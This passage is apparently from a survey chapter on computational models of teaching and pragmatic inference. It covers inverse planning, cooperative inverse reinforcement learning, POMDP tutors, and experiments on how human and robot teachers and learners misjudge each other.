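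Expecting to learn something can also make children copy less. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) had an adult switch on a light with her forehead, either with her hands free or while using them to hold a blanket. When she addressed the infants first, they copied the odd method more often if her hands had been free. When she did not address them, the experimenters detected no difference. In the model, a teacher with free hands who uses her head must want to convey that the head matters. A teacher whose hands are busy has no other way to switch on the light, so she can only be conveying that the light is worth switching on, and an infant with free hands can switch it on more easily by hand.

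These illustrate well what pragmatic inference adds, but they are weaker tests than a prediction made in advance. Ho and colleagues wrote the models after the results were known and had to choose the children's prior beliefs and possible goals, though they checked that the main patterns held over a range of settings.

### Acting for an audience

An animator can use the same reasoning without any task to complete. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, generate short animations by searching for events that lead a simulated viewer to the desired conclusion. In their main examples, a robot and a weak but determined cube of cheese move round a kitchen. To portray a helpful robot, the program maximises

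Σ_t P(the robot wants to help | animation up to time t)

To create a plot twist, the program maximises the probability that the robot wants to help in the first half and the probability that it wants to hinder in the second. In the resulting scene, the robot pushes the cheese to what seems to be its goal, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall.

As with legible robots, Chandra and colleagues had to let the simulated viewer consider that a character might be acting at random. Otherwise, the search could produce behaviour that makes no sense to a real audience.

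In one experiment, 98 people watched animations and judged whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent. For animations meant to show helping, 73% of viewers gave the intended answer, compared with 6% when the characters simply pursued their goals. For hindering, the figures were 62% and 29%. For indifference there was no real difference (73% and 75%). Part of the advantage comes from choosing the scene. The program could pick the starting positions and decide whether the cheese's attempts to move succeeded, while the characters that simply pursued their goals started in random positions and often never met. A teacher showing someone how to tie a shoelace can't control the scene in this way.

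In another test, a hopping lamp was made to look as if it were struggling with a lightweight box. Of the 35 viewers, 69% judged this box to be heavier than one that was actually five times as heavy. The method conveys false things as easily as true ones because its objective contains only the viewer's belief.

### Teaching a robot what to want

The learners in Ho and colleagues' experiments watch the whole demonstration before acting. Ho and colleagues mention a direction for later work in which the teacher and learner both act. Robotics researchers had already defined a version of this case, in which a person wants a robot's help but finds it hard to specify what she wants.

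*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot instead infers the reward by watching a person who acts as if alone. The cooperative version does not need λ. The person gains from informing the robot only because a better-informed robot will do more of what she wants, and the robot has the same reason to learn.

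The 2016 paper shows that this game reduces to a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. Each action in that POMDP combines a robot action with a rule that specifies what the person will do under each possible θ. The POMDP therefore has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| actions, where A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot, and Θ is the set of possible parameters. In a cooking task with six possible recipes, where the person and the robot can each choose one of three ingredients or wait, that makes 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384 actions.

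Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the person's rules. Suppose the robot's plan is to take action a_R and then, after the person's action a_H, to continue with the plan v(a_H). The person knows the full state, including θ, so she can work out which of her own actions leads to the best result. The backup for the plan's alpha vector becomes

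α(s) = R(s) + γ max_a_H Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_v(a_H)(s′)

For example, suppose a person in the two-goal example makes the first move, and a robot then takes her luggage to one of the goals. They both get 5 if it is the right goal, minus the cost of her route. The robot has four possible plans:

| Robot's plan | Vector (G1, G2) | Value if the goals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| G1 after a veer, G2 after straight | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
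| G1 after straight, G2 after a veer | (1, −2) | −0.5 |
| always G1 | (1, −4) | −1.5 |
| always G2 | (−4, 1) | −1.5 |

Under the first plan, a person heading for G1 gets −5 + 5 = 0 by veering and −4 by going straight, so she veers, and the first entry is 0. If she acted as though alone, she would go straight whichever goal she had, the robot would learn nothing, and the expected value would be −1.5. Alpha vectors work here because, once the robot's plan is fixed, her reward depends on what the robot does, and the robot's belief only provides the weights for averaging. They fail for a demonstrator who values the observer's belief directly.

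The person does not have to act optimally. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one given its value. With softmax choices and β = 1, the vector for the first plan changes only slightly, to (−0.07, 1.00).

The new update provably still finds the best policy and reduces the work in each step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. In a cooking problem with two ingredients and three recipes, it cut the time to an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. The change also improved PBVI and POMCP.

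In the larger problems that became solvable, the person's best behaviour included teaching. In one, the meal is either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins with the meat. A person who ignores the robot picks at random between meat and bread if she wants a sandwich, and among all three ingredients if she wants soup. If she picks bread, the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants a sandwich rises only to 0.6. In the cooperative solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting gets her no closer to a sandwich, but it lets the robot infer which meal she wants. In problems with three ingredients, the cooperative pair always made the right meal, while a pair using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

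Real people may find this harder. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) cautions that in more complicated tasks, it could be easier for a person to demonstrate a task well than to teach it optimally, because optimal teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot in a simulation. The robot that expected teaching did clearly better only with five recipes, and each person made just one attempt at that task with each robot. Ten of the 12 preferred it, but participants knew which robot was the "student" and which the "observer", and this may have influenced their ratings. Many said they had behaved much the same with both.

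Malik and colleagues' method also depends on the person seeing everything. Suppose she knows what she wants but, like the agent in the tiger problem, doesn't know which door hides the tiger. The update takes her best action separately in each state, so it would value her choice at 10, as if she opened the right door every time. In fact, at b = 0.5, opening a door is worth −45 to her. In a correct model, her choice would depend on her own belief, which the robot would need to infer along with her wishes. The person and the robot would each also have to allow for evidence that the other had not seen. This is a general *decentralised POMDP*, a problem for several agents who share a reward but not their percepts, and the shortcut no longer applies.

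### When the two sides assume different things

The pragmatic observer's extra confidence is justified only if the agent is demonstrating. In the two-goal example, an instrumental agent heading for G1 goes straight 73% of the time. A pragmatic observer who sees the agent go straight lowers their belief in G1 to 0.203, because they expected the agent to veer, which it had no reason to do.

One way to measure the harm is the observer's average surprise on learning the true goal, where surprise is −ln of the probability the observer had given that goal. An *uncertain pragmatic observer* starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be doing or showing, and infers which is the case along with the goal.

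| Observer | Agent is doing | Agent is showing |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Pragmatic | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Uncertain pragmatic | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Ignores the agent | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The pragmatic observer does best when the agent is showing, but when the agent is only doing, this observer does worse than one who ignores the agent. The literal observer gives up some information but never does worse than it would by ignoring the agent. The uncertain observer gets most of the pragmatic observer's benefit with little of the risk. After a veer, the uncertain observer assigns probability 0.95 to G1 and 0.7 to the agent showing.

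Ho and colleagues applied this last kind of observer to their participants' moves. In both experiments, it rated deliberate teaching as more probable for the Show group, so the moves alone provide some evidence of the demonstrator's intention. Signals such as eye contact or saying "watch this" could provide much more.

Experiment 1b included mismatched pairs, since some observers read that a Do demonstration was meant to teach them. Ho and colleagues found no sign that the instruction helped less in these cases (p = 0.52). This is weak evidence that mismatches are harmless, because the instruction had little effect overall. A mismatch can also do harm that accuracy doesn't show. In the two-goal example, with an agent that is only doing, the pragmatic observer gives the true goal a higher average probability than the literal observer does (0.59 compared with 0.55), but its surprise is also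 greater because it is sometimes confidently wrong.

Demonstrators can misjudge their observers too. Suppose an agent with λ = 2 is heading for G1. If the observer is literal, the agent should go straight, since veering is worthwhile only when λ is above 2.40. If the observer is pragmatic and expects a demonstrator with λ = 5, the threshold falls to 1.27, because going straight does more harm to the observer's inference. An agent that wrongly thinks this observer is literal will therefore go straight when it should veer to reveal its goal.

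Malik and colleagues tested mismatches in simulation, with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often the person and robot made the right meal. "Slips" means that the person makes softmax mistakes or the robot expects them.

| How the person acts | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects teaching with slips | Robot expects no teaching | Robot expects no teaching, with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
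| Teaches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, with slips | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Does not teach | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Does not teach, with slips | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The person's behaviour matters much more than the robot's assumptions about it. When the person teaches, a robot that expects neither teaching nor slips does as well as one that expects teaching, probably because a clear signal such as tomatoes indicates the same recipe either way. When the person doesn't teach, a robot that expects teaching does no worse than one that doesn't, unless the person also makes slips. Likewise, in the luggage example, "G1 after a veer, G2 after straight" is the robot's best plan whether or not a softmax person is trying to teach. In tasks like these, a robot designer may gain more by getting people to teach than by refining how the robot interprets them.

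## Teaching a learner whose knowledge is hidden

A demonstrator who knows an observer's initial beliefs and sees everything the observer has seen since can calculate what the observer believes now. Most teachers lack both kinds of information. A new pupil may already be able to divide fractions, or may have picked up a wrong method that sometimes gives the right answer. The teacher is much like the agent in the tiger problem, except that the hidden state is what the pupil knows, and the teacher can change it as well as find out about it.

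In the teacher's POMDP, the state is the learner's knowledge, and the actions are lessons, questions and stopping. The learner's answers are the observations. The rewards are negative and represent the time spent teaching and the harm of leaving the learner ignorant.

### Quiz, teach or stop

Suppose a learner either knows a skill or does not. A lesson always teaches the skill, and a quiz always reveals whether the learner knows it. The teacher loses 3 points for giving a lesson, 1 for giving a quiz, and 10 for stopping while the learner is ignorant. Let p be the teacher's probability that the learner knows the skill.

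| Plan | Value if the learner knows | Value if not | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach | −3 | −3 | below 1/3 |
| Quiz, then teach if needed | −1 | −4 | between 1/3 and 6/7 |
| Stop | 0 | −10 | above 6/7 |

The quiz plan is worth −p − 4(1 − p), or 3p − 4, which equals the value of teaching when p = 1/3. Stopping is worth 10p − 10, which equals the value of the quiz plan when p = 6/7. The quiz is most useful at p = 0.7, where teaching and stopping are each worth −3 and the quiz plan is worth −1.9.

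An unreliable quiz is useful over a much smaller range. If the learner's answer is misleading 20% of the time, the quiz plan is worth −1.6 when the learner knows and −5.4 when the learner does not. The teacher should then quiz only when p is between 0.63 and 0.74. An unreliable lesson makes quizzing more useful, because the teacher can't be sure the lesson worked. If a lesson works only 70% of the time and the quiz is perfect, a teacher who has just taught an ignorant learner should quiz them. Quizzing, and teaching again if necessary, is worth −2.71 at that point, while stopping is worth −3.

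The teacher doesn't know what the learner knows, so it treats the learner's knowledge as part of the hidden state and averages over it. The value of any plan is then linear in the teacher's own belief, which is why alpha vectors work for this teacher, although they fail for a demonstrator whose reward depends on an observer's known belief μ.

This is true even if the learner's knowledge comes in degrees. Suppose stopping costs 10(1 − m)², where m is the learner's confidence in the right answer. That cost is not linear in m, but if the teacher thinks m is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the expected cost is the average of 6.4 and 0.4, which is 3.4. However, each alpha vector now needs an entry for every possible m.

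The hidden state can include more than knowledge. *Personalized Robot Tutoring Using the Assistive Tutor POMDP (AT-POMDP)* describes a robot that chooses how to help a student while tracking both the student's mastery of the material and their engagement.

### Planning for different kinds of learner

A realistic teacher also needs a model of how lessons change what the learner thinks. Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2016), in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, compared three such models. In one of their tasks, the learner has to work out which of the numbers 0 to 5 each of six letters stands for, which allows 720 possible answers. The teacher can show an example such as A + B = 1, ask a quiz question, or ask a question and then give feedback. These take about 7.0, 6.6 and 12.0 seconds. The learner models are:

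- *Memoryless.* The learner holds one possible answer at a time. If a new example contradicts it, they switch to any answer that fits the new example, even if it conflicts with earlier ones.
- *Limited memory.* The learner also holds one answer, but a new one must fit the last two pieces of evidence as well as the current one.
- *Continuous.* The learner has a probability for every answer and rules out those that conflict with the evidence.

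Suppose the teacher shows A + B = 1 and then C + D = 5, and the learner makes no mistakes. Only eight answers fit both examples, so the continuous learner gives the right one a probability of 1/8. The memoryless learner has only about a 0.027 chance of holding the right answer, because the second example usually makes them abandon what they learned from the first. A teacher who assumes the wrong model can therefore overestimate how much the learner knows.

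Rafferty and colleagues' planner looks two actions ahead in this task and chooses the action that should lead to mastery soonest. They report from simulations and experiments with people that such planning can speed up learning compared with baseline methods. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, rebuilt the system and repeated the simulations, but not the experiments with people. They ran each pairing of teacher and learner 50 times and ended a session as a failure after 120 teaching actions. The table gives the median teaching time in the letter task, counting failed sessions up to the cutoff.

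| Teacher | Memoryless learner | Failed | Limited-memory learner | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 937 s | 50% | 111 s | 0% |
| Most informative example | 462 s | 32% | 42 s | 0% |
| Plans for a memoryless learner | 313 s | 22% | 63 s | 0% |
| Plans for limited memory | 466 s | 18% | 42 s | 0% |
| Plans for a continuous learner | 795 s | 96% | 42 s | 26% |

The continuous learner took 42 seconds with every teacher except the random ones. The last row shows how much harm an overoptimistic learner model can do. After 12 actions, the teacher using that model asked only quiz questions, which have the lowest cost but teach nothing. The system tested the learner after every three actions but used the result only to decide whether to end the session, so the teacher never updated its belief when the learner failed. Brückner and Nioche suggest making these tests part of the POMDP.

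In the second task, the learner infers a rule for a set of numbers, such as "multiples of 7" or "64 to 83". The original simulations showed a clear advantage for planning over choosing the most informative example, but the replication did not. For instance, with the range 64 to 83 and a learner with limited memory, the informative-example teacher took about 230 seconds in the original and 12 in the replication. Planning still helped in some cases with the memoryless learner.

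These results support planned teaching over random teaching, but they don't show that it generally beats a simple rule that never asks questions. The tasks may also be a poor test of whether asking questions helps, because the teacher knows that the learner starts out ignorant. In the quiz-or-teach example, this means that p is close to 0 and the teacher should teach without quizzing first.

A learner's limits can also affect what is worth teaching. In *Rational Teachers Should ‘Lie’ to Bounded Students*, Ham, Arumugam and colleagues model a teacher who weighs how serious the learner's mistakes are against how much the learner must revise their beliefs to take in the lessons. Their example has three possible truths: space is flat, space is curved like a ball, or a general geometry covers these and other cases. If the learner can revise very little, the best lesson is always that a triangle's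 angles add up to 180 degrees, even when this is false.

The reason is the penalty assigned to each mistake. If a learner had to end up with the same belief whatever the truth was, believing in flat space would have an average penalty of 0.33, compared with 0.87 for ball-like space and 1.33 for the general geometry. Ham and colleagues chose the penalties to reflect the idea that oversimplifying is less harmful than overgeneralising, so their simulations show that simplified lessons can be optimal, but not how often they are.

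### People ask more than they need to

In *Ask or Tell*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis compared human teachers with a POMDP planner. The teacher tells a computer-controlled student how to stack three coloured blocks but cannot see the student's blocks. At the start, the teacher sees two arrangements and knows each is equally likely to be the student's. The teacher loses 1 point for each question or legal instruction and 2 points for each impossible instruction. When the teacher ends the round, they gain 10 points if the tower is right and lose 10 if it is wrong.

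Sometimes the teacher does not need to know which arrangement is real. Suppose the goal is to stack red on blue on green. Red may start on blue with green on the table, or on green with blue on the table. Either way, the student should put red on the table, then blue on green, then red on blue. A teacher who gives these three instructions scores 7, while one who first asks where red is scores 6.

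In the first experiment, 50 people each played ten rounds with a student who always answered truthfully and followed instructions. Osborn Popp and Gureckis chose five rounds in which the planner asked a question first and five in which it gave an instruction first. People asked a question first in 82.6% of rounds, and their average score was below the planner's in all ten rounds.

In the second experiment, the students were unreliable, and people adjusted their questions to the situation. Twenty-nine people taught a student who ignored 20% of instructions. They kept asking questions throughout the round, which makes sense because any instruction might have failed. Another 24 people taught a student who gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. They asked more at the beginning, often using a second question to check the first answer. Some of them asked questions even when they could see the student's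 starting arrangement. This student always followed instructions, so they could learn nothing new from the answers.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis suggest that people like to establish what a partner knows before giving instructions, perhaps because they dislike uncertainty in general. Alternatively, asking may save thought, because a teacher who knows the arrangement can plan for that case alone, without having to notice that the same instructions work for both. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

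Asking too many questions may be fairly harmless. In the quiz-or-teach example, always quizzing first adds at most 1 to the loss of the best plan, because the teacher can ignore the answer and follow that plan anyway. Wrongly assuming that an ignorant learner knows the skill adds 7, because the teacher stops, for a loss of 10, instead of teaching, for a loss of 3.

### Working out what a learner needs to see

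A teacher can also learn about a learner by watching, without asking questions. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) describes a teacher that does this with inverse planning. The learner wants to open a door of a particular colour and needs the matching key. Its field of view is a 3 × 3 area in front of it, a 5 × 5 area, or the whole map. The teacher does not know the learner's goal or field of view.

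The teacher first watches the learner in a small grid of 11 × 11 squares. For each possible field of view v, it works out what the learner would have seen and therefore what the learner would believe. It then updates its own belief about the goal g and the field of view v:

b′(g, v) ∝ P(action | g, the learner's belief given v) × b(g, v)

Next, the teacher chooses a demonstration for a new 33 × 33 grid with nine rooms. Each demonstration shows where some of the keys and doors are. A demonstration's utility is the learner's later reward minus a penalty for length. The reward is higher the sooner the learner opens the right door, and the penalty rises to 0.6 for the longest demonstration.

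Suppose a learner gets a reward of 0.9 if it has seen the key and door of the colour it wants, and 0.1 if it has not. The teacher's utility is this reward minus a penalty for the demonstration. The penalty for showing everything is 0.6, so the utility is 0.3. The penalty for showing only the yellow key and door is 0.12, so the expected utility is 0.8q − 0.02, where q is the probability that the learner wants yellow. If four colours are equally likely, q is 0.25 and showing only yellow has an expected utility of 0.18, so the teacher should show everything. Showing only yellow is better when q is above 0.4.

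Grislain and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials for each field of view. The table shows the average utility when the teacher had watched the learner's whole first task and when it had watched only the first ten actions.

| Teacher | 3 × 3 view, whole task | 3 × 3 view, ten actions | Full view, whole task | Full view, ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the learner's goal and view | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
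| Infers them, knowing how learners act | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Infers them, assuming only rationality | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best demonstration for the average learner | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Shows everything | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With a full record of the learner's actions and the right model of its behaviour, the teacher did almost as well by inferring the learner's mind as it would have by knowing it. But with only ten actions and a rougher model, it did worse than teachers that ignored the learner's behaviour.

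The rougher model fails because it treats exploration as random movement. A learner with a narrow view explores systematically and may happen to walk towards the yellow key. If there are three possible moves at each step, a random explorer would make a particular sequence of three moves with probability 1/27. If that sequence led straight to the yellow key, a learner who could see everything and wanted that key would almost certainly make it. The teacher therefore favours the full-view explanation by about 27 to 1 and gives a short demonstration to a learner who needed a different one. The model needs a better account of how learners explore. Assuming a lower β instead made the teacher's inferences about the goal less accurate.

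Even with the right model, a teacher cannot always tell what a learner knows. Grislain and colleagues also tested a toy with 20 buttons, three of which play music. After watching some learners, the teacher cannot tell whether they know that exactly three buttons are musical or have no idea how many are. Showing the three musical buttons lowers the teacher's utility by 0.09. The first kind of learner then gets a reward of 1, but the second kind is still unsure about the other buttons and presses one at random, for an average reward of 0.15. If the two kinds are equally likely, showing three buttons has an expected utility of 0.485, while showing all 20 has a utility of 0.4. The teacher is therefore right to show three, even though showing all 20 would be better for the second kind of learner.

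Modelling the learner makes little difference when the teaching cost is low, because the teacher can show everything. The advantage in the table was measured with simulated learners and depends on the teaching cost Grislain and colleagues chose.

### Teachers who misjudge the learner

Human teachers can misjudge what learners know even when they are free to ask questions. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study by Chi and colleagues in which college students tutored eighth-graders about blood circulation for up to two hours. Afterwards, the tutors tended to overestimate how much their students knew, and they had missed some misconceptions during the sessions.

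In the quiz-or-teach example, overestimating the chance that the learner knows the skill does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true chance is 0.5, so the best plan is to quiz, with an expected loss of 2.5. A teacher who puts the chance at 0.1 teaches at once, for a loss of 3, while one who puts it at 0.9 stops, for an expected loss of 5.

Long tutoring sessions make it hard to tell why teachers fail, so Aboody and colleagues used a simpler task. Twenty people learned that a machine turns on only when blocks B and E are both on it, whatever other blocks are there. Each then wrote between 3 and 20 examples to teach the rule to someone who knew nothing about the machine. On average, they gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7.

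Each set of examples went to ten learners, for 200 learners in all. Only half could predict, with at most one mistake, which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would turn the machine on. Some of the others thought that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

The examples could have taught a learner who considered fewer rules. Suppose a teacher shows that blocks B and E together turn the machine on, but neither does alone. A learner who considers only single blocks and pairs joined by "and" or "or" can conclude that the rule is "B and E". But the examples also fit "any two blocks", which a teacher who already knows the rule may never think of.

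Aboody and colleagues tested this explanation with a model of a pragmatic learner, who assumes that the teacher chose the examples to be helpful. With only simple rules as candidates, the model could infer the right one from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. When rules such as "B, and either E or C" were added, it could do so for only five teachers. A version that treated the examples as randomly chosen needed about one more example on average to reach the same confidence.

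They then showed 200 new learners two similar machines, whose workings suggested that only the combination of blocks mattered, before giving them the original examples. These learners did better. This is good evidence that the teachers had misjudged which rules a beginner would consider, although it comes from a single rule and only 20 teachers.

Leaving a misconception out of the teacher's set of states S is harder to correct than a wrong value of p, because no belief update can give the misconception any probability and the teacher has no reason to choose a question that would reveal it. For example, a learner who thinks any two blocks will work would answer correctly if the teacher asked about B, E, and the two together. The teacher could discover the mistake by asking the learner to explain the rule, which allows answers the teacher did not expect.

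### A learner that corrects its teacher

The learner may be better placed to notice such a mistake if it can work out what the teacher thinks it knows. *Do You Know What I Know?* reports that when children aged six to eight make choices during a lesson, they take into account whether the teacher has overestimated or underestimated their ability.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) gave this ability to a computer learner. A person teaches the learner one of 24 possible rules for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, each with three possible values. One rule is that red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either. The person places one card at a time, and the learner comments on what it has understood. The person ends the session when they think the learner knows the rule.

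Suppose the teacher has put only red diamonds in bin 1 and blue ovals in bin 2. The learner has ruled out fill and number but cannot tell whether colour or shape matters, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. A teacher thinking about colour may see only good examples of the rule and assume that the learner is certain. A red oval in bin 1 would fit all three remaining colour rules but only one of the three shape rules, which would raise the probability of colour to 0.75. A blue diamond in bin 2 would then rule out shape. But both cards look less typical of what the teacher has been showing.

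The learner keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly the teacher favours typical examples. It gives more probability to the models that predict the teacher's cards, and uses them to estimate what the teacher thinks the learner knows. In I-POMDP terms, the learner is a level-2 agent because it models a teacher who is modelling the learner. Callaghan and colleagues keep the computation manageable by using the I-POMDP only to update beliefs, without solving it for the best plan.

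The learner normally makes one statement about its own uncertainty, such as that it is unsure whether the rule is about colour. When it detects a large enough gap between its belief and what the teacher seems to think, it adds a second kind of statement, such as that the teacher seems to want it to know the rule is about colour, but the rule could still be about shape.

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, who each taught three learners in varying order. One was the learner just described. The other two had no model of the teacher and could talk only about their own uncertainty. To make the comparison fairer, they also sometimes made two statements. One did so whenever the described learner's model would have triggered a correction, and the other did so at random.

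| Measure | Result for the learner that models its teacher |
|---|---|
| Information in the next card, after two statements | Higher than with either alternative (p < 0.003 for each) |
| Information in the next card, after one statement | Higher than with random timing (p < 0.001) |
| Cards placed before a successful end | Fewer than with matched timing (p < 0.05), but the overall test was not significant (p < 0.09) |
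| Attempts to end the session too early | No significant difference, though the trend was towards fewer |
| Extra cards after the learner knew the rule | No significant difference |
| Thinking time and session length | No significant difference |
| Usefulness of the comments | 3.62, compared with 3.14 for each alternative (p < 0.005) |
| Teachers' confidence, relevance of comments, pleasantness | No significant difference |

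The information measure compares each card with the most informative one the teacher could have placed at that point. The results for information and usefulness are fairly convincing, but the evidence for shorter sessions is weak, especially given the number of measures. Many participants said that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they could not tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple for better cards to save much time.

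It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from modelling the teacher. The teacher can use the added statement to decide what to rule out next, because it names a possibility that is still open. The learner could identify that possibility from its own belief alone. A useful further comparison would be a learner that says "it could still be shape" at the same moments, without mentioning what the teacher seems to think.
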